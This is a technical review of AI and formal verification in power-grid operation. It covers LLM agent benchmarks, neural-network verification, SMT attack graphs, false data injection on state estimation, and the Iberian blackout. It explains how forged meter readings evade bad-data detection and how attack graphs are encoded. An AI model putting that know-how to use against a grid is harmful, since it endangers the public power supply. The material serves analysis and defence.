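Without feedback, most failures came from permitted actions that did not solve the problem, and many others came from prohibited actions. With feedback, most failed steps were formatting errors. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, often stopped without issuing its final command in the required form. These errors are safer because they leave the grid unchanged and the operator can see that there is no answer.

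The 100% scores need some qualification. To count as a success, a solution had to respect the limits on generators and external connections and keep every load connected, but the test did not check bus voltages or line ratings. The models also relied heavily on the simulator. One tool tries up to 12 actions and ranks them by their effect, and the model is instructed to propose the top one. Mansutti and colleagues compared only language models, so the results do not show how well a short script would have done by always taking the top suggestion. They also ran each combination of model, setup and case only once.

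### Dangerous cases that nobody checked

A solver can check only the cases it receives. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for a claim that an unsafe grid is secure when no validated calculation supports it. An agent can make such a claim even if all its numbers are correct, because it may not have sent the solver the dangerous case.

Konjicija and Peleš tested AgentiGrid on a 200-bus grid with 246 lines and transformers. They asked four models to test the loss of single lines and rank the most critical ones by cost increase, voltage violation or infeasibility. They also asked the models to adjust generator outputs to reduce the cost of a dispatch that was already economic.

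| Model | Attempt to reduce the cost | Infeasible outages found, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No reduction, correctly | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | No reduction, correctly | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Switched generators off, 36.9% cheaper | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Switched generators off, 34.9% cheaper | 1 |

After an infeasible outage, no generator settings can serve the load within the limits, which may mean a blackout. All four models found the outage that raised costs most, by 21.6%, but each missed at least one of the two infeasible outages. Konjicija and Peleš suggest that the models put cost before feasibility because the request listed cost first, and that the models did not go far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines.

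The savings in the second column arose because GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mistranslated the request, changing which generators were running when asked only to adjust their output. The grid had a lot of spare running capacity, so switching generators off saved money, but operators hold such capacity for emergencies. All 12 searches in the study, including four on wind forecasts, ran to completion, so these mistakes could not be detected by checking only whether a search finished.

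Konjicija and Peleš propose giving the models more engineering guidance and checking more outages. Checking more outages is the more dependable remedy, because if a program runs all 246, finding the dangerous ones no longer depends on the model's judgement.

Listing every case becomes impractical for double outages. The 1,354-bus grid in Manoharan's tests has about 1,749 single outages, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Mylonas and colleagues studied this problem on a 39-bus grid with 1,035 pairs, using the DC equations. Each agent could run exact checks on only 80 pairs and had to report the 20 most severe. The table gives averages over eight operating points.

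| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Check pairs at random | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |

A simple script performed best, and its results varied less across the operating points, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. An exact calculation supported every pair that GPT-5.5 reported, but GPT-5.5 left out 70% of the worst pairs. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report at only one of the eight operating points.

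### Asking a logic solver

Some questions about critical systems are about combinations of conditions rather than flows and voltages, such as whether a switching plan could energise a line while a crew is working on it. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also handles arithmetic, so it can work with the town's limits directly. Given r + l = 110, r ≤ 70 and l ≤ 60, with neither output negative, it returns "satisfiable" and an example, such as r = 60 and l = 50 MW. If demand is 140 MW, it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning no acceptable dispatch exists. To prove that a plan always obeys a rule, an engineer has the solver search for a case that breaks it. If the result is "unsatisfiable", there is no such case.

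Novikov, Stopochkina and colleagues, of the Igor Sikorsky Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, used an SMT solver called Z3 to find out which weaknesses make an attack on an industrial control system possible. They first drew each attack as a graph that connects weaknesses in the system to the privileges an attacker could gain, and then converted the graph into a formula. For an attack on a safety controller, the formula is

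(c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ p₁) ∧ (c₃ ∨ c₄ ∨ c₅ ∨ p₂) ∧ (p₃ ∨ c₆),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each c is a weakness in the configuration and each p is a privilege. The first bracket lists ways to reach the controller, the second lists ways to take control of it, and the third lists ways to turn that control into physical damage. The attack needs at least one true entry in every bracket.

To block the attack, the owner has to make every entry in one bracket false. This is impossible for the first bracket, where p₁ is always true because the controller's firmware contains a password the owner cannot change. The second bracket would take four changes and the third only two, so the smallest fix is to correct c₆ and remove p₃. Z3 found this in about 0.002 seconds. Of the 256 combinations of the other eight variables, 180 allow the attack, and Z3 listed them all.

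A person can solve this formula by inspection, but real attack graphs can have hundreds of nodes. The largest example here, based on malware designed to attack Ukraine's energy sector, has 17 variables and 23,520 combinations that allow the attack. Listing them all took 59 seconds, while finding the smallest fix, which consists of three changes, took 0.003 seconds.

The solver's answer is reliable only if the formula is accurate. If the third bracket leaves out another way to cause damage, the two recommended changes will not stop the attack, even though the solver's reasoning is correct. Novikov and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand. A language model could draft them from network records, but a person would still have to look for missing entries.

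### Who checks the specification

Formal methods have traditionally required experts to write both a specification and a proof that the system meets it. Language models could reduce the work of writing both, but the risks differ. A machine-checked proof is written in a language that lets a small program verify each step. If a model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and only time is lost. No such program can check whether the specification describes what people want. Suppose a model specifies that the town's generation must be at least equal to demand, rather than exactly equal to it. The faulty answer of 78 and 40 MW meets that condition at a demand of 110 MW, and a checker would accept a proof that it does.

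None of the power-system benchmarks above tests whether a model can write a formal specification or a machine-checked proof, so they do not show how much of this work a model could take over. Trashchenkov's benchmark does show how easily specifications go wrong. When all the agents failed a task in the same way, he examined the task itself and often found a misleading description, an unstated convention or a comparison that rejected acceptable answers. After he corrected these faults, the agents passed.

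One error was in the program that judged answers to a task about locating a fault on a distribution line from indicators that register the fault current. An indicator registers the current only if the fault lies further down the line, but the program also required a signal from the indicator at the far end of the faulty section. It therefore marked all three agents wrong, although they had given the right location. Trashchenkov's tests had missed the error because the reference solver used the same function as the judging program, so their results matched. By publication, he had checked three of the judging programs against answers worked out by hand.

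The saving from AI-written specifications therefore depends on how much independent review they need. A second specification written by the same model may contain the same mistake. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that they are right, since all three of Trashchenkov's agents failed one battery-scheduling task in the same way even though the task itself was correct.

Some solvers help with the review by identifying a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold. For the town at 140 MW, the set consists of the demand, the line's 70 MW rating and the local plant's 60 MW maximum. Dai and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents use such sets to repair a faulty formulation. But removing any one of the three constraints makes the problem solvable, and the set doesn't show which of them, if any, is a mistake.

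### More autonomy, more structure

Dai and colleagues use the term "autonomy paradox" for their argument that the more freedom an AI system has to act, the more formal structure it needs. An autonomous system acts quickly and at scale, which multiplies the damage from small errors, and rare conditions cause much of the harm. When an AI only advises, a person can use an optimiser to turn its forecasts into a plan. When the AI shares in decisions, they recommend "propose-then-certify", in which an optimisation layer checks each proposal, repairs it if necessary and switches to a cautious policy when monitoring detects a problem. For full autonomy, engineers must design all the rules in advance, including the permitted actions, the limits and who takes over in an emergency.

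The experiments support the middle stage of this argument. Simulator feedback raised success rates for models that had failed about half the cases without it. Dividing the work among three roles did not help in the same way. The best models already had perfect scores on the 89-bus grid, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with three roles than with one. This fits a warning from Dai and colleagues that using one AI to check another is a weak safeguard, because both may miss the same errors.

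They go further and recommend a different kind of generator. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and most diffusion models, which generate images and other data, add randomness at every step. A flow-based generator draws one random starting point and then moves it according to

dX/dt = v(X, t),

where X is the current state and v is a learned function. The same starting point always gives the same result, so an engineer can replay any output and trace where it came from.

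Designers can also build constraints into v. For the town at 110 MW, the generator could start from any split that meets the limits and then change the remote output at the rate

dr/dt = g × (r − 50)(70 − r),

where a network computes g, while the local output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The total stays at 110 MW. The rate falls to zero at 50 and at 70 MW, so the remote output cannot cross either limit, whatever finite value the network gives g. In practice a computer moves in small steps, and too large a step could still jump past a limit.

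Dai and colleagues would use such generators mostly to produce realistic stress tests, such as combinations of extreme weather and outages, and would leave on-off decisions to a separate optimiser. Their paper is conceptual and does not claim that flow-based models perform better. They acknowledge that diffusion models can also run without added randomness, and that a deterministic generator built on a wrong constraint may spread the error faster.

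None of the agents above used a flow-based generator, so the experiments do not test this proposal directly. If a guard checks a single answer against every limit, it does not matter how that answer was generated. But the agents were weakest at choosing which cases to check, and a generator that satisfies every stated limit can still miss a dangerous outage. Searching for the worst cases, which Dai and colleagues also recommend, addresses that weakness more directly.

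### Should language models be there at all?

Dai and colleagues quote a stricter view from Cummings (2025), who writes that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". She argues for banning it from controlling or guiding weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact.

For direct control of equipment, the experiments give little reason to reject her view. All of them used simulated grids, and even a perfect score on 46 cases is weak evidence of reliability. If those cases were a random sample of the ones an operator handles, a true failure rate of 6% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. At that rate, a network with a new dispatch every five minutes would have about 17 failures a day.

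The case for a ban is weaker for planning studies, where engineers can restrict the effects of the model's mistakes. A program can run every outage on the required list, take the limits from the operator's records and copy the solver's figures into the report. The language model can suggest further cases and explain the results, but it cannot remove a case or change a limit. Under these rules, the solver would have reported both infeasible outages to all four models in the AgentiGrid test. A model could still describe them badly, so the engineer who approves the study would need to read the solver's table as well as the summary.

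## How much guarantee survives at realistic size

Researchers disagree about whether formal proofs can cover networks large enough to be useful. Supporters of proof point out that verifiers handle bigger problems every year and that a proven network needs no correction during operation. Giraud and colleagues present their work on AC optimal power flow as a step towards "verified, real-time deployment". Supporters of guards and statistical bounds reply that the bounds a verifier can prove for large networks are too loose to act on or take too long to compute. Most of the evidence comes from Giraud and colleagues' study and from VNN-COMP, the yearly verifier competition.

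### Two networks for the same problem

Giraud and colleagues used four public test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid they generated 55,000 demand scenarios, using 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Loads ranged from 60% to 100% of nominal and tended to rise and fall together. The neural networks are small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each, and follow two designs.

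The generator network predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, and a power-flow program computes the rest of the grid's state. If the program finds a solution, supply matches demand at every bus. But it finds that solution by repeated approximation, and a verifier cannot pass ranges through such a procedure. A proof can therefore cover the generators' active power and voltages but not the line flows. In tests on the 300-bus grid, the generator network overloaded a line by up to 1.77 pu, and no proof bounds the worst possible overload.

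The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus. Multiplying the voltages by a fixed matrix gives the currents, and multiplying voltages by currents gives the power at each bus. These are ordinary formulas, so a verifier can bound every generator output, voltage and line flow. The design also needs no power-flow program, so it ran about 170 to 430 times as fast as the generator network.

### Training against the worst case

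An ordinary penalty reduces violations only in the training cases. Giraud and colleagues added a second penalty that covers the whole range of demand. During training, bound propagation calculates an upper limit on how far each quantity could exceed its bounds for any permitted demand. The program averages these limits, adds the average to the training objective and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

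The order of the penalties matters because power is the product of voltage and current. If the voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 pu and the current between 0 and 2 pu, the power is at most 2.2 pu. If the verifier can only establish that the voltage is below 3 pu, its bound on the power rises to 6 pu. Training therefore runs for 50 rounds without worst-case penalties, then penalises voltages and currents, and after round 300 also penalises the generators' outputs. Halfway through the 1,000 rounds, the program removes half of the weights to make the network simpler to verify.

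The extra penalty barely changed the training time of the generator networks, but it raised that of the voltage network on the 793-bus grid from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. Training for the two larger grids also had to run on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards, because of memory limits and the need for higher numerical precision. The penalty does not slow the finished network, and costs stayed within about 4% of the conventional solver's on all four grids.

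### Searching for a ceiling

After training, Giraud and colleagues used αβ-CROWN, a verifier that combines adjustable linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It can determine whether a violation always stays below a given threshold, but it doesn't calculate the largest violation directly, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search over thresholds.

Suppose a network's true worst overload is 8 MW and the search starts between 0 and 32 MW. The verifier proves that the overload never exceeds 16 MW, so 16 MW becomes the ceiling. The search then tries 8 MW, but the verifier runs out of time. The search treats this as a failure and tries 12 MW, which the verifier proves. If the verifier also runs out of time on 10 and 11 MW, the search ends with a valid ceiling of 12 MW, which is 4 MW above the true worst case.

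The table shows how far the voltage networks exceeded the generators' active-power limits, in pu.

| Grid | Ordinary training: largest in tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Worst-case training: largest in tests | Worst-case training: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
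| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Worst-case training lowered the other ceilings too. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage ceiling fell from 53.0 to 0.35 pu and the line-flow ceiling from 38.33 to 2.12. The generator networks improved less. Giraud and colleagues write that these networks' active-power ceilings fell by at least 55%, but the published figures show a drop of about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids.

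For the ordinary 793-bus network, the true worst case is between 0.75 and 3,820 pu. On the usual base of 100 MW, the upper bound is 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's nominal load. A bound that high is useless to an operator, whereas one of 466 MW is at least of the same order as a large power station's output.

However, the largest violations in the tests did not shrink. On the 793-bus grid, the largest active-power violation stayed almost the same, and the largest voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. Worst-case training clearly made the networks easier to verify. It may also have removed rare and severe violations that 5,000 tests would miss, but the published figures cannot separate the two effects.

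### Bounded is not the same as satisfied

Giraud and colleagues describe their results as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC surrogates. "Verified" here means that the size of each violation has a proven upper bound, so a limit is proven to hold only where that bound is zero. After worst-case training, the bound is zero only for line flows in the voltage network on the 57-bus grid and for generator voltages in the generator network on the 118-bus grid.

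The ceiling on voltage violations, 0.35 pu, is far outside normal tolerance. If the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05 pu, the proof allows anything from 0.60 to 1.40 pu, or 240 to 560 kV on a 400 kV line. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling might have to come down further before widespread use.

The true worst case may be much better than this. Each search was limited to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 on the two larger ones, and Giraud and colleagues expect longer runs to tighten some ceilings. They also repeated the proofs for narrower ranges of demand around 80% of nominal. Nearly all ceilings for the generator networks fell almost to zero, but large ceilings remained for the voltage networks even when the range was very narrow. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to loose bounds on the nonlinear formulas, so more computing time alone may not be enough for the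 voltage networks.

The ceilings also vary between generators. On the 118-bus grid, the ceiling was under 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but it was 10.83% for one generator. The training penalty averages over all the generators, so a few can still have high ceilings.

Giraud and colleagues argue that the remaining generator violations matter less because an operator can simply cut a setting back to its limit. But doing so changes the line flows, as clipping the remote plant's output did in the two-generator town. The line-flow ceiling therefore no longer applies to the corrected settings.

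### Losing the balance at each bus

The more serious gap in the voltage network's guarantee is power balance. The predicted voltages imply an amount of power at each bus, which should equal the demand at any bus without a generator. Training penalises the difference, but none of the proven upper bounds covers it.

On the 793-bus grid, the average error at individual loads was 10.5% of active demand after ordinary training and 15.1% after worst-case training. For reactive demand, the errors were 18.3% and 28.0%. The worst-case penalty lowered the ceilings but worsened the power balance at individual loads. The total error for the whole grid is much smaller because an excess at one bus cancels a shortage at another. For active power, it was 1.3% after worst-case training, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues accept.

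These errors weaken the other proofs. If the voltages imply 85 MW at a bus where customers draw 100 MW, the real flows will differ from the predicted flows, which are the only ones the line-flow ceiling covers. Running a power-flow program afterwards would restore the balance, but it would lose most of the speed advantage, and the proof would no longer cover the result.

Current is especially hard to predict accurately on lines with very low impedance. The current through a line is the voltage difference between its ends divided by its impedance, so on these lines a small voltage error becomes a large current error. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu produces a current error of about 50 pu, or 5,000 MVA at normal voltage and on the usual base. Larger training sets help only slowly, because the voltage error has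 to become thousands of times smaller than the current error an operator can tolerate. As one remedy, Giraud and colleagues plan to explore predicting the voltages of only some buses.

### The yearly competition between verifiers

A study of one verifier cannot show whether that verifier is typical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) compares seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost.

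A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. The best tool on each problem set receives 100 points, and the others receive proportional scores. In the main track, which had 16 problem sets, αβ-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

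Some results support the optimists. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' proofs of a single ACAS Xu property took about 110 hours. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a 116-second limit. αβ-CROWN also settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, though. Some of the image problems change only one pixel, so most of the network's neurons never switch between on and off. The 793-bus voltage network has only 750 hidden neurons, but the proof covers wide variation in 503 loads, each with an active and a reactive part.

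*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of competition problems that use image classifiers trained to be provable. With 1,000 seconds per problem, αβ-CROWN still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%, and the figure rose to 14% for one of the wider networks. At 1,000 seconds each, the unsettled problems alone used about 35 days of computing time.

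### The power-flow problems

One of the problem sets, ml4acopf, comes from researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, and extra layers calculate how far each prediction violates the limits on power balance, line flows, generator outputs and voltages. These properties include the balance at each bus, which Giraud and colleagues' ceilings do not cover. The largest networks have 402 inputs, two for each of 201 loads, so they represent a grid about the size of the 300-bus one.

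The table shows the 2025 results for the 69 problems.

| Tool | Reported as verified | Falsified | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 30 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 52 |

SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its 54 results are therefore not proofs, and its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

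αβ-CROWN's 91% success rate looks much better than the ceilings on the 793-bus grid, but the problems are easier. Each one starts from a load pattern with a known feasible solution and allows only a limited change around it. The designers also chose the size of the change and the permitted violation so that a simple search for counterexamples would fail. The permitted violation is therefore not an operator's tolerance. A proof shows that the network behaves acceptably near one load pattern, by a standard that the designers adjusted to suit the test.

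The five counterexamples are good evidence that verification is valuable. A simple search had missed all of them, and a developer who relied on it would have considered those networks safe.

Interest in the power-flow problems has grown. Their set, ml4acopf, was in the secondary track in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list it in the main track for 2026. A set enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. αβ-CROWN won again overall in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the help of a language model, and PyRAT came third among 13 tools.

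### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. The competition penalizes a wrong "verified" result only if another tool finds a counterexample, so its scoring can miss a false proof. Two of the problem sets therefore have known answers.

The first, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks. Half of its 100 problems have a violation. In 2025, αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unsettled but made no mistakes, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

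SoundnessBench is a harder test, with networks trained to contain violations that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. All 50 of the 2025 problems had such a violation, so any reported proof probably indicates an error in the verifier. αβ-CROWN found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 proofs, and CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. The αβ-CROWN result deserves some caution because its developers also designed the test.

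The organisers scored the competition in two ways. The 30 false proofs earned points when a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' computers, but NeuralSAT and CORA each lost 150 points for the same answers when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Because of rounding, two computers can calculate slightly different outputs for the same input, so a violation that is real on one may disappear on the other.

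The tolerance also changed the result on a set of image problems. NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 claimed proofs for 200 problems. With the tolerance, 19 of those claims were wrong and its score fell to zero. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which may explain the errors. If so, the table includes statistical estimates among its proofs.

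Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. A counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not treat the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof. This is fair to the tools, but some false proofs may go unpenalised.

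A difference of one millionth of a per unit doesn't matter for a power line, but a programming error could hide a violation of any size. αβ-CROWN, which Giraud and colleagues used, gave no wrong answers in 2025 under either rule, so there is no particular reason to distrust their ceilings. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that verifiers should eventually have to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An operator would then need to trust only that program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

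### The distance to a real transmission grid

Chen and colleagues restored AC answers from DC ones on a European grid model with 9,241 buses, nearly 12 times as many as Giraud and colleagues' largest grid. Worst-case training of the voltage network took 8 hours for 300 buses and 28 hours for 793. If training time kept scaling the same way, 9,241 buses would take about a month. That estimate rests on only two grids, and loose bounds may become a bigger obstacle than training time.

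The proofs also cover only the intact grid, with fixed lines and loads of at most 100% of nominal. Losing a line changes the matrix that turns voltages into currents, so N-1 security would require a separate proof for each outage. Manoharan's 1,354-bus grid has about 1,749 such outages. Operators also switch lines for maintenance, and each new layout would need its own set of proofs.

Klamkin and colleagues have already used methods that check individual answers at this size for DC dispatch, and Chen and colleagues have done so for the AC problem. However, Chen and colleagues' strict method, which repairs each answer with a conventional solver, saved little time over using the solver alone. A network proven to give only acceptable answers would not need this repair, so it could save much more time.

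Settling the dispute in favour of proof would require proving that a neural network for a grid of about 10,000 buses never violates constraints by more than operators already accept. The proof would have to cover the full range of demand, the outage of any single component, and the power balance at each bus, and a second program would have to confirm it. No published result comes close to this.

A much easier experiment would show whether the present weakness lies in the network or in the proof. The binary search sometimes finds actual demands that break a limit, but Giraud and colleagues publish only the ceilings. A longer search for the worst such demand on the 793-bus grid would give a lower bound on the worst violation. If some demand produces a voltage violation close to 0.35 pu, the network is unsafe without a guard, and a better verifier would only confirm it. If the worst violation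 found is close to the 0.05 pu seen in tests, most of the ceiling is probably slack in the proof, which better verifiers could remove.

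## Whether the written constraints describe the real system

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the specification lists the conditions that matter and that the model of the system predicts what the equipment will do. If the town's line can carry only 66 MW on a hot day, a network that provably never exceeds 70 MW can still overload it. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Some supporters of formal proof want engineers to write out the full model and specification so that experts can inspect and improve them. Critics answer that nobody can model a physical system well enough for a proof to guarantee much about how the real one behaves. Supporters of guards can take a middle position, because measurements from the running system may reveal the model's errors.

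### DC answers on an AC grid

The gap is easiest to see in the DC form of optimal power flow. Baker (2019) proved in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* that if power flows on at least one line, no set of generator outputs can satisfy both the DC and the AC equations. The DC equations ignore losses, so total generation equals total demand. Real lines lose some power as heat, so generation must exceed demand. If the town's line loses 2% of the 70 MW it carries, the DC optimum of 70 and 40 MW leaves the town 1.4 MW short.

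Operators correct for losses, for example by having one generator make up the difference. Baker argues that the DC voltages and angles still violate the AC equations after this correction. That proof is less secure because it treats all the conductance terms at a bus as positive, whereas in the standard equations they have mixed signs and nearly cancel. The conclusion still holds for practically any real grid, since the two sets of equations would agree only by coincidence.

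It is more useful for an operator to know how far a DC dispatch has to move to meet the AC limits. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) starts from an approximate dispatch and lets more and more generators depart from it until the grid meets every AC limit without cutting off customers. The paper applies this method to a public collection of test grids. The table gives averages, with costs relative to an accurate AC solution.

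| Starting point | Share of generating capacity that had to be free to move | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DC solution | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC solution with a loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

The two relaxations replace the AC equations with convex ones that are easier to solve. The percentages count a generator's whole capacity even if its output barely changes, so they overstate how much power moves. They are also estimates, because finding the true minimum would take too long on large grids.

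Johnson and Shin did not test machine-learning surrogates, but a surrogate that reproduced the DC optimum perfectly would need the same correction as the DC solver's solution. In the last row, even an AC solution with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸ needed adjusting, partly because the test holds the other generators' outputs exactly fixed.

The DC form's main advantage is also shrinking. Johnson and Shin cite an AC problem with 78,484 buses that a graphics card solved in about 16 seconds. Solving the AC problem while also deciding which generators to switch on remains much harder.

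### False readings that add up

An accurate model still gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the town's demand is 110 MW, with the line carrying 78 MW and the local plant producing 32 MW. If an attacker changes only the line's reading, to 70 MW, the discrepancy is visible because the two readings add up to only 102 MW. If the attacker also raises the plant's reading to 40 MW, the readings match the demand and the screen no longer shows the overload.

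The same trick works on a whole grid. Control rooms estimate the grid's state x from meter readings z, which in the linear model are

z = Hx + e,

where H describes the network and e is the measurement error. The program chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the residual, z − Hx̂, as small as possible, and a large residual indicates a bad meter. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can avoid this test by adding Hc to the readings, for any false change of state c. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

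z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is exactly what it was before.

An attacker needs to know the network and control enough meters to produce false readings that obey the same physical laws as true ones. A model that enforces Kirchhoff's current law will accept these readings, and so will a guard that reads the same meters. The remedy has to come from outside the model. If the operator secures enough meters to determine the system's state from those meters alone, faking a different state would require changing at least one secured reading, which the attacker cannot do.

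### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the official European investigation by 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. The panel found no single cause, and the factors it lists concern conventional equipment, rules and procedures, not AI. The blackout is a test of whether written limits captured what kept the grid safe.

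The failure was an overvoltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise it. Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active output, whatever the voltage. The collapse developed in these steps:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, two oscillations spread through the grid. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which also raised the voltage.
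2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical power factor this removed about 100 megavars of absorption.
3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped. The grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of absorption.
4. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, plants producing another 1,655 MW tripped. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more trips.
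5. From 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, notes that disconnecting customers raised the voltage again.

Some written conditions held and others failed.

| Written condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spain's 400 kV grid stays below 435 kV | Apparently met until after the first plants had tripped |
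| A voltage violation on the official incident scale lasts more than 30 seconds | Voltage exceeded 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, so Spain had no recorded violation |
| Renewable plants keep a fixed power factor | Plants that followed the rule made the voltage rise faster |
| Conventional generators meet their reactive-power reference at least 75% of the time | Several large ones did not |
| Plants stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age | Some protection settings disconnected plants earlier |

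The second row comes from the investigation's classification, which *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces. This classification grades incidents after they happen and is not an operating limit. The last two failures appear in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report.

### Whether a steady-state check would have warned

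The ordinary voltage check would have passed just before the first large trip. Albustami and Taha, citing the official report, put the voltage on the 400 kV grid near Granada at 417.9 kV, which was below Spain's limit and even below the 420 kV limit that Portugal uses. The transformer still tripped on overvoltage because protection often measures the voltage on the other side of a transformer or inside a plant's own network, where it can be higher relative to its limit.

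The grid would probably have passed an N-1 check too. According to Bialek, transmission voltages were still below 435 kV when the next group of plants tripped, about 19 seconds after the Granada trip. A simulation of the loss of that one transformer that left out the other plants' protection settings would have shown the grid within its limits. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the events together "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion".

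EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes voltages in many places rising above the normal range and into the emergency range during the morning. Whether the grid was within its limits therefore depended on which range was used as the limit, and a tighter limit might have triggered an alarm earlier in the day.

A different steady-state calculation could also have shown the danger. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, reconstructed the grid at 12:30 and disconnected renewable generation step by step. At one southern substation, the voltage control had a margin of 1,268 MW before collapse. Reversing the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour would have raised the margin to 2,964 MW, so that switching, which had calmed the oscillations, had also removed more than half of the margin. The generation lost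 in the three trips exceeded what remained.

Rouco made this calculation with hindsight for the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, which also sponsored EPRI's review. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in the outcome, and blames generators that broke the voltage-control rules. The official panel found fault on several sides, including with rules that did not specify how quickly generators must respond.

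Steady-state calculations also leave out time. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was in use. Staff had to switch in the rest by hand and could not do so fast enough, so a calculation that counts the remaining capacity as available describes a state the grid could not reach in time.

Albustami and Taha propose a check that accounts for time. For each possible event, it simulates the voltage at every overvoltage relay (the device that disconnects a plant) and compares it with the relay's threshold and delay. They tested the check on four benchmark grids and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Within the relays' time window, the check flagged every event that caused a further trip and never declared a plant safe that then tripped. The tests were simulations in which the relay settings were available or had known bounds,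 and the Spanish operator did not have all of this information.

### Assumptions that nobody checked

Red Eléctrica says its daily calculations always assumed that every generator would follow the rules. Several did not, so the grid in the calculations had more voltage control than the real one. This error would have passed into any surrogate trained on the calculations and any proof about that surrogate.

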